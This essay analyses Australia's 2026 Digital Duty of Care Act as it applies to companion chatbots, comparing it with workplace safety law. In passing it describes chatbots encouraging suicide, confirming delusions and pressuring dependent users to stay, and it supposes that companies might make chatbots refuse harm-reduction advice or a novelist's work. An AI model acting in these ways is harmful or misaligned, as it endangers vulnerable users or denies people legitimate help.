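On 25 November 2026 Australia's Parliament passed an Act that places a general duty on online services, including chatbots, to provide a safe online environment so far as is reasonably practicable. The Act takes its central test, what is "reasonably practicable", from workplace safety law. It should cover a chatbot that encourages someone to take their own life, or one that fosters a child's dependence. It probably doesn't cover an adult's dependence or delusion, at least until a minister adds these to the list of harms.

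The Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), an exposure draft released for comment in September, shows how closely the drafters followed safety law. The government renumbered several sections before the bill reached the Senate, and Parliament amended it, so clauses of the Act may differ from the draft.

### From a review to an Act

The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, has relied largely on orders to remove particular material and on industry codes. An independent review found that this framework, which dates from 2015, had not kept pace with the internet, according to the Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026). One of the review's main recommendations was a duty to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. The government promised such a duty in November 2024, when the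 minister at the time told Parliament it would be a "more systemic approach", according to an Australian Government transcript.

Progress was then slow until 2026. The Australian Government published its response to the review on 14 April and an issues paper, *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026), in May. It released the draft bill on 8 September and allowed two weeks for comments. Anika Wells, the communications minister, introduced the bill on 15 October.

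The most important change for companion chatbots came in the House of Representatives, where independent MP Kate Chaney proposed adding chatbot behaviour that "simulates emotional intimacy" and fosters a child's dependence in place of human relationships. The government agreed after Prime Minister Anthony Albanese voiced concern about people who call a chatbot their best friend, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026). Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* explains that the amendment requires services to protect children from this behaviour but does not stop children from using chatbots.

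The conservative opposition would not support the bill, so the government needed the Greens in the Senate. The government and the Greens reached a deal on 24 November (The Queenslander, *Social media overhaul poised to pass as deal reached*, 2026). The Senate passed the bill by 36 votes to 23 and the House by 97 to 43 (Faisal, *Australia Passes Digital Duty of Care Law*, 2026). The Act gives users a right to sue and allows fines of up to 5% of a company's global revenue (Stan, *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech*, 2026).

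The earlier maximum was A$109.2 million, according to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces Digital Duty of Care bill for online platforms*. That was about 50 times the fine a company faces under the model safety Act for exposing someone to a risk of death. A fine based on a percentage of revenue is a much bigger threat to the largest companies, and ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026) describes possible fines in the billions. It would matter less to a company like Character.AI. Even if every month had matched its best month of 2025, five per cent of its revenue would have been about US$3 million.

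The draft set the duty to begin 12 months after royal assent, which would mean around the end of 2027. The draft's new powers over removal notices would start the day after assent.

### The workplace test, with privacy added

Section 25H of the draft defines "reasonably practicable" in almost the same words as section 18 of the model Work Health and Safety Act, and both require cost to be considered last. Judges would not have to follow workplace cases, because the two Acts have different purposes, but lawyers for both sides would almost certainly cite those cases.

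The one factor the draft adds is a measure's effect on the privacy that "an ordinary reasonable person would expect", including whether that effect is grossly disproportionate to the risk. A company considers this at the same stage as cost. A chatbot company often can't find a user in danger without examining what he wrote, whereas an employer can usually fit a guard to a saw without learning anything about the person using it.

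The table compares the draft with the model workplace laws, except in its last row, where the right to sue comes from the Act.

| | Workplace law | Digital duty of care |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty | Any business or undertaking | Whoever provides the service or can control it day to day |
| Who it protects | Workers, and other people whom the work may put at risk | People in Australia, with wider protection for children |
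| Which harms | Any risk to physical or psychological health | A list of serious harms for adults, and an open-ended category for children |
| Risk assessment | Usual, but a business may skip it if it already knows the risk and how to control it | Written, at least once a year and before any risky change |
| Order of controls | Eliminate the risk first, then follow a hierarchy in most jurisdictions | None |
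| Consultation | Workers and their elected representatives | None with users |
| Senior officers | A personal duty of due diligence | No separate duty |
| Proof in court | A breach, beyond reasonable doubt | A breach, on the balance of probabilities |
| Right to sue for a breach | None under the safety Act itself | Yes |

The rules on assessments are stricter than those most employers face. Under section 26A, a company must identify all reasonably foreseeable risks, the design features that cause them and the people they may affect. It must also record how well and for how long it expects each safeguard to work, and why. The company must keep the assessment for at least six years and give it to the Commissioner within 30 days of a request.

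These rules would have applied to the GPT-4o update, since it was a change that could introduce new risks. They would also have applied to GPT-5.6 Sol, whose self-harm score had fallen in simulated conversations. OpenAI would have had to explain in writing why it expected its safeguards to be good enough, and the Commissioner could have read the explanation. But the 30-day limit is slow for software. OpenAI released and withdrew the GPT-4o update within five days, so the Commissioner might have received the assessment weeks after the danger had passed.

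### What the draft left out

The draft's most serious omission is that it sets no order of controls. It mentions eliminating and minimising risks when it defines what is reasonably practicable, but no clause requires a company to try elimination first. A company must manage design features "appropriately" and take "effective measures as necessary". It could therefore choose a helpline banner over a change to the model and argue that the banner was effective. The draft also has no equivalent of the Victorian rule that training can't be the main control.

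The only kind of safeguard the draft names is the "user empowerment tool", a setting that lets people control features such as recommendations. A safety inspector would rank such tools well below a change to the chatbot itself, because a dependent user would have to decide to restrict the thing he can't stop using. The tools may still help someone who is only annoyed by his feed.

The Commissioner could partly repair this omission. She may set benchmarks and extra requirements for risk assessments, so she could make companies list the stronger measures they considered and explain why they rejected them. She may also publish guidelines on meeting the duty. But a company could depart from guidelines more easily than from a hierarchy written into law.

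The draft also gives users no representative and no right to be consulted before a service changes. Companies in classes chosen by the Commissioner would need a complaints process, which helps users who know that something has gone wrong. Researchers may do more to help users who haven't noticed a problem. The draft provides for access to companies' data and for "sock puppet" identities, which the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) lists among the bill's research provisions. If these provisions let a researcher pose as a lonely 14-year-old for several weeks, the researcher could learn more about a companion app than its complaints figures would show.

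The part of the draft that creates the digital duty does not require individual officers to exercise due diligence. A regulator might instead rely on the digital duty itself, which applies to any "person" who can exercise day-to-day control of a service. In law a person can be a company or a human being, so the head of a companion app could arguably be responsible alongside the company. That responsibility is much less clear than under the workplace rule, which sets out what officers must learn about and check.

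The Commissioner's orders are also weaker in one respect, because she must reasonably believe that a company has breached the duty before she can issue one. She can then direct the company to take specified action to prevent another breach, much as an improvement notice does. A workplace prohibition notice, like the one that stopped the university's redundancy meetings, doesn't require a breach. Before a launch, the closest she could come to such a notice would be to argue that the company had failed to assess the risks properly.

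It is also unclear what the eSafety Commissioner could do if a foreign company ignored her. The Online Safety Act applies to conduct outside Australia, which avoids much of the legal argument over where a company did its work, but collecting a fine could still be difficult. The draft does let her order an app store to remove an app designed mainly to create fake nude images, normally within 24 hours. A similar power over companion apps that defy a direction would make the duty much harder to ignore.

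### Which chatbot companies it covers

The draft covers services that let users generate material with AI and share it through another online service. Users do not have to show that they are "other persons" or that a chatbot's reply is "work carried out", as they would under section 19(2) of the workplace safety Act. A companion app with no sharing button could still be covered, because users can copy a reply into an email. The draft also separately covers "designated internet services", a broad category in the Online Safety Act that includes most websites and apps that give people access to material. According to Faisal, the Act applies to chatbots.

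A chatbot's behaviour also has to count as "material or conduct". Its replies are fairly clearly material. Under the draft, conduct can cause harm whether or not a user engages in it, so it shouldn't matter that the chatbot isn't a user. The House amendment supports this reading, because the amendment would make little sense if chatbots could not engage in conduct.

It is less certain whether the company that built the model owes the duty. Suppose an Australian start-up runs a companion app on a model rented from a large American developer. The start-up provides the app and controls it from day to day, so it owes the duty. The developer can retrain the model, but it probably doesn't provide the app or control it in the same way. Workplace law deals with similar problems through duties on designers and suppliers, although these are poorly suited to software. The draft covers firms that make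 or supply equipment for online services but has no clear equivalent provision for firms that supply models.

Small apps could also avoid the duty. The minister may exempt a service that poses little risk to Australians *or* one that few Australians use, so a companion app with 2,000 Australian users might qualify even if it were unusually dangerous. A better rule would exempt only services that meet both conditions.

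### Adults who become dependent or deluded

For adults, a safe online environment is one that protects them from "seriously harmful material and conduct". The Point's *What is the Digital Duty of Care, and will it work?* (2026) still quoted that phrase a week before the bill passed. The draft's list includes material that encourages people to consider suicide, harm themselves, use illegal drugs or commit crimes. It therefore covers the worst replies in the simulated crisis conversations that Liao and colleagues studied, and would also cover the companion that encouraged a man's plan to kill the Queen.

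Most delusions don't involve a crime. If a chatbot agrees with a woman that her neighbours are reading her thoughts, it isn't encouraging anything on the list, although she may stop sleeping and lose her job. The list also omits dependence. If the divorced man who talked to his companion for five hours a night lived in Brisbane, the chatbot could ask him why he was leaving so soon without the company breaching any of the listed prohibitions. The draft protects only children from harm caused by design features, so it wouldn't cover him if the app's notifications or long memory harmed him.

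A child in his position would have much better protection. Even before the House amendment, the draft covered any material or conduct that "could inflict serious harm to a child". That would include a chatbot that confirmed a boy's belief that his classmates were spying on him. The amendment explicitly covers dependence, but only where the chatbot also simulates emotional intimacy. A girl who asks a homework assistant to make every decision for her might be dependent on it even if it doesn't simulate intimacy, and her parents would then have to rely on the general category of serious harm.

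The strongest argument for covering adults is the risk assessment requirement. A company must identify "all reasonably foreseeable risks, including those relevant to" the duty, which implies that some of these risks fall outside the duty. The company must then take effective measures to address the assessment, and failing to do so is itself a breach. Adults' dependence on chatbots is foreseeable, so on this reading the company must include it in the assessment and act on it.

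In a commentary, UTS (2026) is sceptical of broad readings like this. It accepts that the assessments could conceivably cover any type of risk, but sees little sign that companies would have to deal with dangers to democracy or media freedom, because the draft defines a safe online environment so narrowly. The case for including dependence is stronger than for those examples because dependence harms a particular user. However, the requirement to address assessments has no "reasonably practicable" limit of its own. If it applied to every foreseeable risk, companies would face a stricter rule for dependence than for encouraging suicide, and a court might well conclude that the government never intended this.

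So the narrow reading is more likely, although the assessments would still be useful. The Commissioner could request them from every large companion app and see how many adults use each one for hours a night. The draft allows her to advise the minister on emerging kinds of harm, and lets the minister add to the adult list material or conduct that may cause serious harm. The minister could add replies that pressure people to stay, or that repeatedly confirm a delusion, without a new Act. Until then, the company would have acknowledged the risk of dependence in writing, but an adult who became dependent would have no clear right to protection from it.

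The right to sue has the same limits if it depends on a breach of the duty. Taylor (2026), in *Digital duty of care laws*, describes the law as giving users more ways to seek compensation, which could matter a great deal to a family whose son died after a chatbot encouraged him. Unlike the Commissioner, the family would presumably have to prove that the breach caused their loss. The woman who believes her neighbours are reading her thoughts might have no breach to sue over.

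### Is a conversation with a chatbot private?

The draft exempts "lawful communications occurring in private solely between consenting adults". A company that sells companion chatbots might try to use this exemption, since conversations with a chatbot that a user regards as his girlfriend feel very private.

The argument should fail because only one adult takes part, and a chatbot can't consent. A company isn't an adult either, so it wouldn't help the company to say that the conversation is really between it and the user. The exception evidently exists so that messaging services don't have to police what two people write to each other, whereas a chatbot's replies are the company's own product.

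The duty is harder to apply to group chats. If two friends add a chatbot to their chat, their messages to each other may still be private communications between adults, but the bot's replies are not. A company could satisfy the duty by checking the bot's replies, and it would need a good reason to search the friends' messages too.

Without the exception, a lone user's privacy depends on the test of what is reasonably practicable. The new factor therefore matters, because some of the most effective measures a company could take to protect him would involve reading his conversations.

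### Should a person read the conversation?

Suppose a companion app has 500,000 adult users in Australia each week, and the Commissioner wants trained staff to review conversations that show acute distress. If OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT applies, 0.15% of users, or 750 people, would show signs of suicidal planning or intent each week.

In this invented example, the company could use a broad detector, which catches 90% of the 750 people and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, or a strict one, which catches 70% and wrongly flags 0.1%. Each review takes ten minutes, and a reviewer costs A$120,000 a year and spends 30 hours a week on reviews.

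| Each week | Broad detector | Strict detector |
|---|---|---|
| People correctly flagged | 675 | 525 |
| People missed | 75 | 225 |
| People wrongly flagged | About 5,000 | About 500 |
| Reviewers needed | 32 | 10, including cover for nights and leave |
| Annual cost | A$3.8 million | A$1.2 million |

The first factor in the draft is the likelihood of "the harm concerned", which for an adult is exposure to material that encourages suicide. That likelihood depends on how often the chatbot gives dangerous replies to those 750 people. Real users differ from simulated ones, but an app that performed anything like the companion apps Liao and colleagues tested would almost certainly put somebody at risk every week. The next factor, severity, also supports review because the harm may be death.

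Even if the company had chosen not to measure distress, it couldn't easily claim ignorance, because OpenAI has published its estimates and Character.AI assigned risk scores to users it flagged.

Human review is also available, since OpenAI's staff already check some cases involving teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's. Whether it is suitable depends on what the reviewers can do and how quickly. They could reduce a user's exposure to dangerous replies by moving him to a safer model or suspending a character that was encouraging him. They might also call an ambulance, but they may not know where he lives, and a duty to protect people from harmful material doesn't obviously include a duty to rescue them. A reviewer who opens the conversation two hours later may be too late to protect or rescue him.

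The reviewers would be workers, so their employer would owe them the ordinary duty on psychosocial hazards. They would read about suicide all day, much as the insurer's staff watched fatal crashes. The company would have to limit how many of these conversations each person read, which would raise the cost. Because the detector is broad, the reviewers would also spend most of their shifts on false alarms.

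Even so, cost is a weak objection. The strict detector costs A$2.40 per user a year and the broad one less than A$8, and neither cost seems grossly disproportionate to a risk of death. A start-up with 5,000 users would have more trouble, because it would need someone on duty at night to review about ten conversations a week. It could share a review service with other small companies.

Privacy changes the answer. An ordinary person would not expect a stranger to read what he tells a companion app, and a line in the terms of use probably wouldn't change that. With the broad detector, staff would read the conversations of 5,000 people a week who had shown no signs of suicidal planning, which amounts to about 260,000 mistaken reviews a year. The strict detector would cut that to 26,000. If users knew that staff might read their conversations, some might stop confiding in the app or move to a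 less careful one. Review could then leave the most secretive users in more danger.

The company should therefore begin with measures that expose less of users' conversations. It could switch every conversation flagged by the broad detector to a safer model without anyone reading it, and offer users the chance to talk to a person. Staff would step in only when the strict detector found an explicit plan or when the safer model was also giving bad replies. They would see the relevant messages without the user's name unless they needed it to send help.

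On these numbers, that limited review looks reasonably practicable, but reading every broadly flagged conversation does not. A reasonable judge could disagree about the broader review. Reading 260,000 conversations by mistake is a serious intrusion, but the broad detector would also find 150 more people at risk each week, and the legal test is whether the intrusion is *grossly* disproportionate. Better detectors would change the result, so a company would have to repeat the assessment as its technology improved.

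A company could also use its users' privacy as an excuse for not examining any conversations. The privacy factor limits monitoring of people, but it gives the company no reason to avoid testing its chatbot. It could run the tests with thousands of simulated users, who have no privacy to protect, and fix the bad replies it found.

### Objections to the law

The main political objection concerned free speech. The opposition argued in the Liberal Party's *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form* that the draft "goes too far" and lacks adequate safeguards for speech and journalism. The Queensland Council for Civil Liberties' *Digital Duty of Care* makes the most practical version of the argument, which is that companies that fear fines will remove anything doubtful, so the law will in effect delegate censorship to them.

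This objection is weaker for a chatbot's replies than for social media posts, because blocking a bad reply doesn't silence a citizen. But users also have an interest in what they can learn and discuss. The draft's list includes material that "instructs" illegal drug use, so a cautious company might stop its chatbot from telling a 20-year-old how to reduce the danger of a pill she will take anyway. It might also refuse to help a novelist write about suicide, or turn away someone who is grieving.

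The government made some allowance for this by including a category of "excluded material" in the bill that reached the Senate. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee considered public health and harm reduction material, public interest material and religious material under that heading. A harm reduction exclusion would help the 20-year-old if it covered a chatbot's replies as well as a health service's leaflet. It would do less for the grieving user, because providers aren't fined when a chatbot is needlessly cold to an adult.

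*Comments to Australia's Senate Standing Committees on Environment and Communications*, by two researchers at an American technology policy institute (Johnson and Ambrose, 2026), argues that the bill's broad definitions would complicate compliance, that its enforcement powers threaten encryption, and that a private right to sue would lead to frivolous lawsuits. The encryption argument has less force for most chatbots, because the company's servers usually have to process a message in readable form before the model can answer it. The concern about lawsuits is more serious, because a frank risk assessment could become a claimant's best evidence, so lawyers may advise companies to write vague ones. The draft's requirement to record the basis for each judgement would make vagueness riskier, provided the Commissioner reads the assessments.

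The opposition also thought, with some justification, that the draft gave the communications minister too much power. The minister could add to the lists of harmful material, decide which design features have bad effects, require particular user tools and exempt whole classes of service. A future government might list speech it disliked as harmful.

The minister must make these decisions by legislative instrument, which either house of Parliament can usually overturn, and must first seek the Commissioner's advice on most of them. The draft doesn't require that advice for user tools or for deciding what counts as a social media service. Removing the minister's power to add harms would reduce the danger of abuse, but Parliament would then have to pass a new Act each time a chatbot harmed people in an unexpected way. A sensible compromise would be to let the minister add only harms for which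 the Commissioner has published evidence.

UTS argues the opposite, that the protections are too narrow. In the case of adults who use chatbots, this criticism is more convincing. The list was written largely with harmful posts in mind, but a companion chatbot can hurt someone over several months without sending a single message that would look dangerous on social media. Workplace law avoids this problem by covering any risk to psychological health and limiting the duty to what is reasonably practicable. The drafters borrowed the "reasonably practicable" test but, for adults, applied it only to a list of forbidden material.
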